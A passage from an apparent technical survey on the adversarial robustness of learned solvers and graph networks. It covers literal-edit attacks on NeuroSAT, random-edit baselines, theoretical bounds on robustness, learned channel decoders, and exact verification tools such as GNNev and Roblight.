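A 0.2% budget is about one literal for a formula of average size and nearly two for the largest formulas. The estimate is rough. Selsam and colleagues give "almost 200" clauses for 40 variables, which would make 840 literals, but they also say that one literal is one out of a thousand. *G4SATBench* prints 0.3 where the original has 0.7, although it says that the parameters are the same. A value of 0.3 would shorten the average clause to 3.8 literals and lower the budget for an average formula from 1.2 literals to 1.1. With any of these figures, the attacker had one or two edits.

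Negating a literal takes two edits, a deletion and an addition. For many of the formulas that flipped at 0.2%, the budget allowed only one edit, so the attacker can only have added or deleted a literal. That was enough to change the solver's answer, even though a known solution still satisfied the formula.

The paper gives no rule for rounding fractions, which matters at this budget. Rounding down would give no edits to formulas with fewer than 500 literals. By the estimate above, these have fewer than about 20 variables and make up roughly a third of a test set spread evenly from 10 to 40 variables. The whole drop in accuracy would then come from the other two thirds, where more than half of the correct predictions must have flipped after one edit. Rounding up would give the smaller formulas one edit and most of the others two. NeuroSAT looks fragile either way, but the same accuracy figure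 would correspond to different minimum edit counts. At a 5% budget, rounding changes the number of edits for an average formula by only about 3%.

### Why unsatisfiable formulas were harder to flip

NeuroSAT was far more robust on unsatisfiable formulas than on satisfiable ones, which may be because it answers "unsatisfiable" by default. An attacker can flip its answer on a satisfiable formula by disrupting the process that leads to a solution, since the network then falls back on the default. On an unsatisfiable formula, the attacker must make the network switch suddenly to confident "satisfiable" votes even though no solution exists.

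The edit rules make this harder still. Deleting a literal from a violated clause can't make it true, and adding a new clause doesn't change the existing ones. So under these two rules, every assignment to an unsatisfiable formula violates at least as many clauses after the attack as before.

This matters if networks like NeuroSAT work by reducing the number of violated clauses, and there is some evidence that they do. Li and colleagues compared several trained networks with conventional algorithms and found that the networks learned something similar to greedy local search, which repeatedly changes an assignment to satisfy more clauses. The networks had much more difficulty learning to backtrack, which is how a solver can prove that no assignment works. *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (2025) describes its trained network as an implicit MaxSAT solver, one that tries to satisfy as many clauses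 as possible. If an attacker can only tighten an unsatisfiable formula, the edits create no better assignment for such a network to find.

The rule for satisfiable formulas is less restrictive because it allows literals to be both added and deleted. Deletions can remove other solutions, or leave a clause with only one literal that is true in the known solution. For example, if the known solution makes all three variables in the clause (v₁ ∨ v₂ ∨ v₃) true, the attacker may delete v₂ and v₃, so that every solution must have v₁ true. A search that was approaching a solution with v₁ false must then find a different one. Additions can also mislead the network, for example by making a clause look easy to satisfy with an assignment that violates other clauses.

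NeuroSAT's robustness on unsatisfiable formulas does not show that it has learned why they have no solution, since a constant answer of "unsatisfiable" would be even more robust on them. A single accuracy figure for both kinds of formula can also hide most of the effect of an attack. With equal numbers of each, 20% accuracy on satisfiable formulas and 90% on unsatisfiable ones would average out to 55%.

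The direction of the asymmetry probably depends on the training data. Selsam and colleagues also trained the same architecture on data in which every unsatisfiable formula contained one of three small unsatisfiable cores. The resulting network, NeuroUNSAT, classified all the test formulas correctly, apparently by recognising the cores. When one literal in a core was negated, it correctly stopped treating the pattern as a match, since the change made the core satisfiable. Deleting a literal from the core would also change the pattern but leave the formula unsatisfiable, so an attack with deletions might affect NeuroUNSAT as the attack on satisfiable formulas affected NeuroSAT. This is an untested guess based on how the network seems to work.

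### Hard for the network or hard for any solver

Geisler and colleagues describe the instances they found as model-specific, meaning that they are hard for the network under attack in particular. An attack could in principle also lower accuracy by turning easy formulas into ones that are hard for every solver.

For unsatisfiable formulas, this follows partly from the edit rules. A solver can prove that a formula has no solution by trying values for variables one at a time and abandoning each branch as soon as it makes some clause false. If the attacker only deletes literals, any branch that made an original clause false also makes the shortened clause false. If the attacker only adds clauses, the original clauses still end the same branches. The original proof therefore still works for the edited formula, so the shortest proof can't be longer than before. A real solver's running time could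 still rise, because it may try the variables in a worse order after the edits.

There is no equally simple guarantee for satisfiable formulas, since deletions can leave fewer solutions to find. But these formulas are small problems for a conventional solver. On the 40-variable formulas, MiniSat backed out of a failed branch almost ten times on average and made somewhat more than a hundred elementary inferences. Checking the known solution is easier still, since it takes one pass through the clauses.

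### Matching the attack by luck

Geisler and colleagues also counted how many random sets of edits they had to draw before one matched the loss reached by L₀-PGD. For satisfiable formulas, the average was 1,257 draws at a 1% budget and 9,532 at 5%. They stopped each search after 20,000 draws.

The cut-off can make both averages too low. Suppose a match would take 500, 2,000, 15,000 and 100,000 draws for four formulas, a true average of 29,375. If the evaluator stops at 20,000 draws and records the last formula as 20,000, the average falls to 9,375. Leaving that formula out lowers it to 5,833. Statisticians call such data censored, because some values are known only to lie beyond a limit.

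If unfinished searches entered the average as 20,000, the average of 9,532 at the 5% budget means that at most 48% of the formulas reached the limit. At the 1% budget, at most 6% did. The 5% average is therefore much less certain than its four digits suggest. Reporting the median and the number of unfinished searches would avoid most of this difficulty, because the cut-off doesn't affect the median as long as more than half of the searches finish.

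A gradient step takes roughly as long as three ordinary runs of a network, so the attack's 500 steps and 20 final samples take about as long as 1,520 runs. At a 1% budget, random drawing needed slightly fewer runs than that on average, although some very long searches may have been stopped at the cut-off. At 5%, it needed at least six times as many. In computing time, the gradient search therefore has only a small advantage over random drawing at the lower budget, and the advantage grows with the number of edits that have to work together.

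Matching the loss is also a stricter requirement than flipping the prediction. L₀-PGD can continue to increase the loss after the network gives the wrong answer, and a random set of edits has to match the final value. The random search probably flipped the prediction on some formulas long before it matched that loss.

### Fine-tuning on attacked formulas

A common defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the training inputs and trains the classifier to label the edited versions correctly. Geisler and colleagues fine-tuned NeuroSAT this way, and its accuracy under attack rose from 50.0% to 54.0%.

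The starting value is much higher than the accuracy of under 20% on satisfiable formulas, so it most likely combines results for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. The four-point improvement could then mean eight points on the satisfiable half, or a mixture of gains and losses. Either way, the gain is small. Similar training by Abad Rocamora and colleagues roughly doubled BERT's accuracy under one-character attacks, although one character is a much smaller budget than dozens of literals.

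Geisler and colleagues point out that a sufficiently expressive solver does not have to trade accuracy for robustness under their rules. Every edited formula has a definite label, which the rules provide, so a solver that is correct on all formulas is also correct on the edited ones. By contrast, in many classification tasks researchers explain such disappointing results by a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. If some edited inputs really belong to another class, or if the label is only probable, a classifier may have to give up correct answers to become more stable.

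So the task does not explain the weak result. The cause may be the network, the amount of training or the computing needed to generate attacks. A full attack of 500 steps on every training formula takes roughly 500 times as much computing as an ordinary training step on it, and the edits go out of date as the network changes. With an attack that needs less computing, the network may learn to resist only the edits that attack can find.

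### Adding cities to a route

The route solvers tackle the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Some receive a target length and predict whether a round trip that short exists, which makes them classifiers like NeuroSAT. Others propose a route, and the evaluator measures how much longer it is than the best one. If the best route is 40 km and the network proposes one of 42 km, the gap is 5%.

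Adding a city usually changes the best route, so the attacker needs a rule that gives the new one without solving the problem again. Let Z be the new city, and write c(A, B) for the distance between two cities. Inserting Z between A and B lengthens a route by

detour(A, B) = c(A, Z) + c(Z, B) − c(A, B)

Suppose P and Q are neighbours on the old best route. If no other pair of cities, neighbouring or not, has a smaller detour, then inserting Z between P and Q gives the new best route.

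The proof starts with any round trip through all the cities, including Z, where A and B are the cities on either side of Z. Removing Z and going directly from A to B leaves a round trip through the old cities, which can't be shorter than the old best route. The trip with Z is therefore at least as long as the old best route plus detour(A, B). Since detour(P, Q) is the smallest detour, no trip can be shorter than the old best route with Z inserted between P and Q.

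For example, the best route through four cities at the corners of a square with 10 km sides follows the sides and is 40 km long. A new city 1 km outside the middle of one side adds a detour of 0.2 km between the two cities on that side. The next-smallest detour, across a diagonal, is 3.0 km. The rule therefore applies, and the new best route is 40.2 km long. If the classifier's target length was 40.1 km, the correct answer changes from yes to no, and the evaluator knows this without running a solver.

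A city in the exact centre fails the condition because it lies on both diagonals. The detour through it between opposite corners is therefore zero, but opposite corners are not neighbours on the old route. Inserting the city between two neighbours still gives the best new route, at 44.1 km, but this argument can't prove it. Like the rules for formulas, this rule is sound but excludes some edits whose correct answer an evaluator could establish in another way.

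To add several cities, the attacker applies the rule repeatedly, each time treating the cities already added as part of the original set. Only the number of new cities is discrete. Their positions can change by any small amount, so the attacker can use gradients to adjust the coordinates directly, without the fractional edits used for formulas.

The learned route solvers also did poorly with five added cities, and Geisler and colleagues concluded that none of the solvers they assessed generalised well to small changes in the problem. However, five cities enlarge a 20-city problem by a quarter, while one literal is less than 0.2% of an average formula. The route results show that the weakness isn't limited to SAT, but because the changes differ so much in relative size, they don't show whether route solvers are more or less fragile than NeuroSAT.

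In 2023, *ROCO* extended these robustness tests to 14 combinations of solvers and optimisation problems, including conventional solvers. It treats the solver as a black box and needs no optimal solutions, because it permits only changes that can't make the best possible cost worse. For instance, shortening a road can't lengthen the shortest round trip. If a solver returns a longer route after that change than before, the evaluator can count a failure without knowing the best route for either version.

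### Learned SAT classifiers since 2022

The NeuroSAT figures appear to be the only ones from a literal-edit attack on a learned SAT classifier. Later research has mostly tested how well such networks handle formulas of other sizes and types.

Those tests can make the same architecture look much more robust. *Structure based SAT dataset for analysing GNN generalisation* (2025) trained NeuroSAT on random formulas with three literals per clause and 4.7 clauses per variable, then varied that ratio. Accuracy rose from 95.5% at the training ratio to 99.4% at 6, and also rose to 97.6% at 3.5, where formulas have about a quarter fewer clauses. A far smaller change caused wrong predictions in Geisler and colleagues' copy of the network because an attacker chose it for each formula. High accuracy across a range of random formulas therefore doesn't imply a high minimum edit count.

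Other changes of formula type do raise error without an attacker. *A Geometric Perspective on the Difficulties of Learning GNN-based SAT Solvers* (2025) reports a test error of 31% for NeuroSAT on random formulas with three literals per clause and 56% with four. It relates the error to curvature, a measure of how easily information passes between neighbouring parts of a graph. One version of the measure correlated with the error at 0.98, though across only four sets of formulas. If poor communication between distant parts of a formula makes errors more likely, curvature might also help predict which formulas flip after a few edits, but testing this would require an attack.

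Gal, Ascher and Haber (2026), in *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction*, create more training data by building new formulas around a chosen solution or a built-in contradiction. They avoid editing existing formulas because changing a single edge can change the correct label. Generating a pair of 200-variable formulas, one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable, takes 7 milliseconds, compared with 525 when a solver has to supply the labels. At 1,000 variables it takes 39 milliseconds, and they estimate that the solver-based method would be too slow to be practical.

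This method would also make a larger version of the NeuroSAT experiment possible. The attack on satisfiable formulas requires one known solution, while the attacks on unsatisfiable formulas only require knowing that no solution exists. Gal and colleagues' generator provides this information with each formula, so an evaluator could attack classifiers on formulas with a thousand variables and know every correct label. However, formulas built around a planted solution may be easier than others of the same size, so the edit counts would apply mainly to that kind of formula.

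## Comparing with random edits, and why they do so little

Accuracy may fall under attack because the attacker found a few edits that matter, or because the classifier does worse on any altered input. To tell which, the evaluator runs a random baseline, which draws edits at random from the same permitted set, uses up the same budget and measures accuracy again. If random edits lowered accuracy as much, the search would have added nothing, and the result would show only that the classifier is sensitive to edits in general.

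NeuroSAT lost five points of accuracy on satisfiable formulas when random edits changed 5% of the literals, and about sixty when an attacker chose the edits. Most of the damage therefore depends on which literals change.

For a fair comparison, the random edits should also match the chosen ones in kind. Most cells in a formula's table are empty, so if every cell is equally likely to change, about 94% of random edits add a literal. If the attack mostly deletes literals, part of the gap may come from comparing deletions with additions. An evaluator can check this by running a second random baseline with the same mix of additions and deletions as the attack.

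### A classifier with ten important components

An invented example shows how large the gap can be. An input has 1,000 components and a margin of 3.5, and the prediction flips when the margin falls below zero. Editing any one of ten important components lowers the margin by 2. Editing any one of the other 990 changes it by only 0.05, lowering it for half of them and raising it for the rest. The effects of separate edits are additive.

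An attacker who knows each component's effect can lower the margin by 4 by editing two important components, or 0.2% of the input. Two random edits do the same only if both hit important components. Of the 499,500 possible pairs, 45 qualify, so this happens about once in 11,000 draws.

Fifty random edits, or 5% of the input, include no important component in about 60% of draws and exactly one in 32%. In these draws, the small effects of the other edits almost never add enough to flip the prediction. The remaining 8.5% of draws include at least two important components and usually flip it, though the small effects occasionally offset enough of the change to prevent this. In all, about 8% of draws succeed.

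| Edits | Margin lowered by the best edits | Margin lowered by random edits, on average | Random draws that flip the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.009% |
| 10 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.4% |
| 50 | 22 | 1.0 | 8% |
| 180 | 28.5 | 3.6 | about 50% |

Random edits need a budget of about 180 to succeed half the time, ninety times what the attacker needs. If every edit instead lowered the margin by 0.1, it wouldn't matter which components changed, and the attacker and the random baseline would both need 36 edits.

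In general, an attacker with a budget of Δ lowers the margin by the sum of the Δ largest effects. If the average effect is w and the standard deviation of the effects is s, random edits lower it by roughly

Δ × w ± √Δ × s

as long as Δ is a small share of the components. The first term is the average harm, and the second is the typical variation between draws. In the example, w is 0.02 and s is about 0.2, so fifty random edits lower the margin by 1.0 ± 1.4.

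Here the random edits fail mainly because they miss the important components. Even when every component matters equally, random edits can cancel each other out. Suppose the margin is 4.9 and each edit moves it by 0.5, with half of the possible edits raising it and half lowering it. Ten edits chosen to lower the margin flip the prediction. A hundred random edits change the margin by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so they flip the prediction in fewer than one draw in five. No budget raises their chance above one half, because they are as likely to raise the margin as to lower it.

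The effects of edits in a real network don't simply add up. When two edits work only as a pair, a random draw has to include both, which widens the gap between random and chosen edits.

### What random errors reveal about the nearest error

A similar gap exists for inputs that can change by any amount, such as images. Suppose the boundary between two predictions is flat and lies at distance r from the input. An attacker moves the input straight towards it. A random direction in d dimensions is mostly parallel to the boundary, and typically only about 1/√d of the movement brings the input closer. Random noise therefore has to be about √d times as large as the attacker's change to reach the boundary, or about 55 times as large for an image made of 3,072 numbers.

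Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this relation for flat boundaries and extended it to boundaries that curve only slightly. For a single random direction, the extension requires the boundary's radius of curvature to be at least 5d times r, which is more than 15,000 times r for the image above. The factor of √d also describes only a typical direction, since some run almost parallel to the boundary. Still, the predictions closely matched their measurements on deep image classifiers, which suggests that the boundaries near real images are fairly flat.

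They also considered an attacker who is limited to a random subspace of m dimensions but can search it for the smallest change that flips the classifier. That change is about √(d/m) times the worst-case change r. If m is 1% of d, the attacker needs a change only about ten times r, so searching even a small subspace recovers much of the attack's strength.

The same is true in the ten-component example. If an attacker may edit only 100 components picked at random, there is a 26% chance that those 100 include at least two important ones, in which case two edits still suffice. There is a 39% chance that they include exactly one, and the attacker then also needs about 30 of the small edits. This helps explain why searching random blocks of possible edits, as PR-BCD does, can work well on large graphs.

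The factor √d is a ratio of distances, not edit counts. Changing k cells in a table of zeros and ones moves the input a distance of √k, and an attacker can only make whole edits.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the same geometry to estimate the distance to the nearest error from the error rate under random noise. If the boundary is flat, and noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate causes errors at a rate μ, then

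distance to the nearest error = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is about −2.33. With σ = 0.1, the nearest error is therefore 0.23 away. In an image with 3,072 numbers, the noise itself typically moves the input by 5.54. A classifier can thus be right on 99% of such noisy copies and still make an error at less than a twentieth of that distance.

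Most test images from two standard collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, came close to this prediction, even though neural networks don't have flat boundaries. For a picture of a panda, one network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle", at a typical distance of about 31 from the original. The formula puts the nearest such error at 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. When any wrong label counted, the search found an error at 0.024, so the estimate based on a single wrong label was about ten times too large for this image.

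If errors under random noise and errors under attack both depend on the distance to the same boundary, moving that boundary farther from the inputs should reduce both. Ford and colleagues found that training on noisy images and training on attacked images each improved both kinds of robustness, but each improved its own kind more. They also found that measuring accuracy under noise could expose defences that only make gradients vanish. Such a defence can block a gradient attack without moving the boundary, so it doesn't improve accuracy under random noise. Proofs of robustness for classifiers that vote over many noisy copies of an input also rely on the link between noise and nearby errors.

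### A limit for classifiers of random bits

In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) proved a limit on the robustness of any classifier that makes some errors, assuming that every input string of n bits is equally likely. They count an edit as successful when the classifier's answer on the changed string is wrong.

A random string of n = 1,000 bits has 500 ones on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. Suppose a classifier is wrong on only the 1% of strings with the fewest ones, about 463 or fewer. Half of all strings have 500 ones or fewer, so changing at most 37 ones to zeros turns any of them into an error. An attacker who can flip 37 bits, or 3.7% of the string, can therefore raise the error rate from 1% to 50%.

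Errors grouped in this way are the hardest to reach. For any other set of errors of the same total size, 37 flips do at least as much damage. Diochnos and colleagues also prove a simpler bound that holds for every n:

flips needed to reach 50% error ≤ √(−n × ln μ / 2)

where μ is the initial error rate. For n = 1,000 and μ = 0.01, this gives 48 flips, or 4.8%. Their more general formula, which also covers targets above 50%, is looser and gives 67. All of these bounds grow with √n, so they are a smaller share of longer inputs. The 37 flips become about 117 for 10,000 bits, which is 1.2%.

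Scattered errors are much easier for an attacker to reach. If the 1% of wrong answers were spread over the strings at random, the classifier would be wrong on about ten of the 1,000 strings that differ from any given string by one flip. An attacker could then produce an error from almost every input with one flip, while a random flip would produce one only 1% of the time.

NeuroSAT's accuracy on satisfiable formulas fell below 50% when an attacker changed 0.2% of the literals. That percentage isn't directly comparable with the limit of 3.7%, which is about eighteen times larger, because the theorem counts every position that could change, and a 40-variable formula has about 16,000 of them. NeuroSAT also started from an error rate of 21% on these formulas. For 16,000 random bits and that starting error, the limit is about 51 flips, whereas the attacker had two edits.

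Even this comparison is only suggestive, because formulas don't meet the theorem's assumption. Only about 6% of the cells in the table are 1s, compared with about half of the bits in a random string. The cells also depend on one another, because the generator keeps adding clauses until the formula has no solution.

The theorem lets the attacker change the correct answer, which the edit rules for formulas forbid. Diochnos and colleagues show how much this can matter, using a simple learning algorithm on 100-bit strings. The correct answer is "yes" when 20 particular bits are all 1, but the algorithm usually learns to require all 100. On a random string, it takes about 50 flips to change the learned rule's answer. Setting the 20 relevant bits to 1 takes only about ten flips and makes "yes" the correct answer, while the learned rule still gives "no". An edit rule that keeps the correct answer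 fixed would forbid those ten flips.

*Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) removes part of the assumption by proving a limit that grows with √n for any inputs with independent components, even when zeros are far more common than ones. It doesn't provide the constants needed to calculate that limit for n = 1,000. The paper also covers inputs generated one part at a time, with each part depending on the earlier ones. There, changing one part also affects how later parts are generated, so the final input may differ from the original in many more places than the attacker changed. This second result therefore doesn't limit the minimum edit count of a finished formula.

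The comparison suggests that NeuroSAT is more fragile than its error rate alone would require. Even on random bits, a classifier with the same error rate could in principle withstand many more edits if its errors were grouped together.

### Random noise and learned decoders

An error-correcting code adds redundant bits to a message, and a decoder uses them to recover the message from a noisy radio signal. Random changes are an ordinary part of the decoder's input. In *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026) attacked two learned decoders, ECCT and CrossMPT. As a control, they also applied random perturbations of the same size, to separate the effect of the attack from general sensitivity to noise.

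The budget limits the total size of the change rather than the number of edits, so every received value can change slightly. The paper gives the limit as 0.1% of the signal's length as a vector, but elsewhere describes it as 0.1% of the signal's energy, which would be about 3% of the length. The random baseline has the same limit under either reading, so the comparison still holds.

With a 49-bit code and fairly little channel noise, CrossMPT made one error in about 50,000 blocks. The extra random noise raised the error rate to one in 9,800, and the attack raised it to one in 26. The figure of 50,000 is imprecise because it is based on only about 20 errors in a million test blocks, but the attack's effect is far too large for that to matter.

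The next table covers a longer code, with 121 bits per block, at the same noise level. Lei and colleagues computed the attack on ECCT and then applied the same perturbations to the other decoders. Min-sum and sum-product are conventional algorithms.

| Decoder | Blocks per error, no extra perturbation | With random perturbation | With the attack made for ECCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECCT | 11,000 | 3,600 | 17 |
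| CrossMPT | 17,000 | 3,800 | 55 |
| Min-sum | 2,000 | 1,900 | 1,300 |
| Sum-product | 15,000 | 14,000 | 10,000 |

Lei and colleagues never searched for perturbations aimed at the conventional decoders, so the large advantage these decoders show in the last column might shrink under an attack designed for them. The random column avoids this problem because random perturbations need no search. They made CrossMPT's errors more than four times as frequent but hardly affected sum-product, even though the two had similar error rates beforehand. So the learned decoder was more sensitive to this extra noise.

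Lei and colleagues also looked for a single perturbation that would harm many signals. On the 49-bit code, one such perturbation caused one error in every 640 blocks. It did far more damage than random noise but less than an attack tailored to each signal. Part of the weakness therefore comes from directions that many inputs share, and an attacker can exploit these without seeing the particular signal.

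### Random edge changes in graphs

Random deletions can even be useful in graphs. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *DropEdge*, removed a random share of the edges on each pass through the training data, then tested the network on the complete graph. On the citation graph Cora, the accuracy of an ordinary graph network rose from 86.1% to 86.5% with two layers, from 78.7% to 85.8% with eight, and from 71.6% to 74.6% with 32. Some of the smallest gains may come from having an extra setting to tune, but the seven-point gain with eight layers is too large for that explanation.

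Suppose a paper has ten neighbours, seven in biology and three in physics. Deleting five edges at random leaves neighbours that are still 70% biology on average. Physics gets a majority only if all three physics edges survive, which happens one time in twelve. An attacker can produce a physics majority every time by deleting five biology edges.

Random deletion leaves the average unchanged, so Rong and colleagues describe it as a way to generate varied copies of the same graph. It also slows over-smoothing, the tendency of nodes in deep graph networks to end up with nearly identical vectors. *On Provable Benefits of Depth in Training Graph Convolutional Networks* (2021) reports that training accuracy and the gap between training and test performance both fall as more edges are deleted. Random deletion may therefore help partly by making the training graph harder to memorise.

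Networks can also tolerate random changes at test time without any benefit to accuracy. In *Informed, but Not Always Improved* (2025), graph networks that used background knowledge remained stable when up to 30% of the edges were removed at random, and when up to 40% extra random edges were added, even though every new edge joined nodes from different clusters. One explanation in the paper is that short paths still connect nodes within a cluster. With 90% of the edges gone, one of the networks still did 2.6% better than a network that used no edges. In other cases, such stability may only mean that a network makes little use of its edges.

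Random additions are less neutral than random deletions. Most edges in a citation graph join papers on the same subject, but with seven subjects of equal size, six out of seven random new edges would join papers on different subjects. Random additions are therefore harmful on average, and the average harm grows in proportion to the number of edits, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number. *Revisiting Edge Perturbation for Graph Neural Network in Graph Data Augmentation and Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which adding random edges mostly failed to improve node classification.

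Resistance to random edges should also be tested separately from resistance to attacks, as *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) does. Training with random perturbations improved accuracy when the test graph had up to 30% extra random edges, and a separate set of tests used edges chosen by attack algorithms.

### One draw, many draws and informed draws

A random baseline normally uses one draw per input, or the average over several draws. An evaluator who tries N random sets of edits and keeps the most damaging one is running a simple attack. If each draw flips the prediction with probability p, at least one of N independent draws does so with probability

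1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

In the ten-component example, a single draw of fifty random edits succeeds about 8% of the time, the best of 20 draws about 80%, and the best of 50 about 98%. With two edits per draw, the best of 20 succeeds 0.2% of the time, and an evaluator would need about 7,700 draws for an even chance of success. A baseline described only as "random edits at a 5% budget" could therefore mean almost no damage or almost complete failure of the classifier, depending on the number of draws.

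The average success rate of random edits over a test set doesn't predict the success rate for the best of N draws per input. Suppose random edits flip 8% of predictions on average. If every input has an 8% chance of flipping on each draw, the best of 50 flips nearly all of them. If 8% of the inputs flip every time and the others never do, the best of 50 still flips only 8%. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator has to draw several sets of edits for each input and record the results separately.

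A fair comparison with L₀-PGD also depends on the number of draws, because L₀-PGD's last step keeps the best of 20 sets of edits. Keeping the best of 20 uniformly random sets would show how much of L₀-PGD's success comes from having 20 tries.

Random draws can be very inefficient because a failed draw doesn't improve the next one. Etesami and colleagues studied attackers who learn only whether each input they try is an error. They proved that for some sets of errors covering half of all bit strings, a list of nearby strings chosen in advance can't reliably contain an error if its length grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

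In the proof, the errors lie on one side of a flat boundary whose direction the attacker doesn't know. A typical string of a million bits has a score about 1,000 from the boundary, and each flip moves the score up or down by 2. Ten thousand random flips mostly cancel out and move the score by only about 200, but about 500 flips that all move it toward the boundary are enough to reach it.

Etesami and colleagues also give an algorithm that uses each answer to choose its next query and needs only on the order of √n flips. It has to test some strings outside the permitted distance to do this efficiently. Within that distance, every answer before the first success is "not an error", so the attacker could have planned all the queries in advance. Attackers who see scores or gradients learn more from each failure, so this result doesn't limit them.

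Picking the best of N draws also resembles a common way of improving training data, in which developers generate random variants of their examples and keep the hardest. Geisler and colleagues point out that the model doesn't guide how these variants are made, and they take their weak random baseline as a sign that this method might find little.

An attacker who knows nothing about the network can still choose better random edits by knowing something about the input. In the ten-component example, suppose the attacker knows that all ten important components are among a particular 100. Two random edits within that group succeed once in 110 draws instead of once in 11,100, and fifty random edits there succeed about 99% of the time.

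Liu and colleagues used class labels to choose which edges to change. To improve a classifier's accuracy, they removed edges between nodes of different classes and added edges within classes. To reduce it, they did the reverse. On PubMed, the accuracy of the GraphSAGE network was 85.1% without changes, 87.4% after the helpful changes and 83.5% after the harmful ones. They edited only the training part of the graph, so the harmful version is a poisoning attack and not a test of a fixed classifier.

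They also tried cutting bridges first, which are edges whose removal splits a connected part of the graph in two. On Citeseer, changes based on class labels alone reduced the accuracy of another network, DAGNN, from 75.3% to 73.8%, and cutting bridges as well reduced it to 64.1%. The second attack made more edits, which may partly explain its larger effect. Comparing it with the same number of random cuts would show how much the choice of bridges contributed.

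## Proving that fewer edits cannot flip the prediction

An attack that flips a prediction with seven edits proves that the minimum edit count is at most seven. Proving that three edits cannot flip it requires ruling out every permitted set of three edits, and a proof of this kind is called a certificate. If a certificate covers a budget of two edits, the minimum is at least three, so together with the attack it places the minimum between three and seven. A better attack can lower the upper bound and a better certificate can raise the lower bound, but the exact minimum is unknown until the two bounds are equal.

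A classifier's certified accuracy at a budget of Δ edits is the share of test inputs that it labels correctly and that have a certificate for Δ edits. Its true accuracy under the worst Δ edits is at least the certified accuracy and at most its accuracy under an actual attack limited to Δ edits.

### Writing the question as constraints

For small networks, a verifier can close the bracket completely. Suppose a classifier labels a paper "biology" with a margin of 4. The paper's own features contribute −0.5 to the margin, and its three neighbours contribute 2, 1.5 and 1. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ equal 1 if the attacker deletes the corresponding edge and 0 otherwise. The question "can Δ deletions change this prediction?" then asks whether these constraints have a solution:

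−0.5 + 2(1 − p₁) + 1.5(1 − p₂) + 1(1 − p₃) ≤ 0

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ ≤ Δ

With Δ = 2, the left side of the first line can't go below 0.5, so there is no solution, and two or fewer edits cannot flip the prediction. With Δ = 3, it reaches −0.5, so the minimum number of edits is three.

In a network with several layers, deleting an edge also changes the messages that other nodes pass on, so the contributions are no longer fixed numbers. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) presents GNNev, a tool that writes constraints for every layer and gives them to a general-purpose solver. Any solution is a set of edits that flips the prediction, so a proof that no solution exists certifies that no allowed set of edits can flip it.

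GNNev speeds this up by computing the range that each value in the network can take. For example, if five neighbours send the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the attacker can delete two edges, at least three messages remain, so their sum is at least 6. GNNev then starts with only the last layer's constraints and lets the values from earlier layers fall anywhere in their ranges. If this looser problem has no solution, the prediction is safe. Otherwise, GNNev adds the previous layer's constraints and tries again.

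Liu and colleagues tested networks with three layers and 32 numbers per node in the hidden layers. In an easier version of the task, which checks only one rival class per node, GNNev determined whether up to ten deletions could flip the prediction for every node in the citation graph Cora (2,708 nodes), taking 8 seconds on average.

Predictions about whole graphs were much harder to verify because every node affects the answer, even though the ENZYMES graphs average only 33 nodes. Within five minutes per graph, GNNev settled all 600 at a budget of one deletion, 152 at five and 544 at fifty. Large budgets are easier than moderate ones because nearly every graph then has a flip to find; only two of the 544 settled graphs were robust.

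The sizes of the larger graphs are a poor guide to what GNNev can handle, because the test nodes in the fraud-detection graphs Amazon (11,944 nodes) and Yelp (45,954 nodes) had at most 200 nodes within three steps. The only new edge the attacker could add into each node was one selected at random, so a "robust" result covers very few of the possible additions.

GNNev can also verify robustness to changes in node attributes. On Amazon and Yelp, changing a single attribute caused wrong predictions in up to 75.8% of tasks. The attribute could take any value between the smallest and largest in the data, so a big change can count as one edit. The constraints also give every nearby node its own range, so "one attribute" may mean a different value at many nodes. In a narrower test that is easier to interpret, only the length of usernames on Amazon could change, within a range of 1 to 10, and 29.1%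 of predictions flipped.

### Exact edit counts for a citation graph

*Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) replaces the general-purpose solver with its own search, Roblight. Roblight first treats every edge the attacker may change as undecided and computes the range of scores over all the ways to settle them. If no rival class can win anywhere in that range, the prediction is safe. Otherwise, Roblight picks an undecided edge, usually one close to the target node, and splits the problem into one case where the edge changes, which uses up an edit, and one where it stays the same. It also runs the network on actual edited graphs during the search, which often finds a flip quickly.

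They compared the two tools on four-layer networks with budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10 deletions and a limit of 300 seconds per task. The networks differ in whether a node takes the sum, maximum or mean of its neighbours' messages. The times are averages over solved tasks only, so they favour the tool that left more tasks unsolved.

| Graph and network | Roblight solved | Roblight time | GNNev solved | GNNev time |
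|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, sum | 99.9% | 0.22 s | 75.0% | 23 s |
| Cora, maximum | 99.8% | 0.36 s | 65.5% | 94 s |
| Cora, mean | 100% | 0.11 s | 69.0% | 24 s |
| CiteSeer, sum | 99.8% | 0.13 s | 93.3% | 15 s |
| CiteSeer, maximum | 99.7% | 0.26 s | 83.2% | 71 s |
| CiteSeer, mean | 99.9% | 0.09 s | 88.4% | 14 s |

Roblight can also compute the minimum edit count itself. For the network that takes sums on Cora, with deletions only and ten minutes per node, the results were:

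| Deletions needed to change the prediction | Nodes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 580 |
| 2 | 349 |
| 3 | 172 |
| 4 | 94 |
| 5 | 39 |
| 6 to 8 | 10 |
| Robust | 1,447 |
| Not settled in time | 17 |

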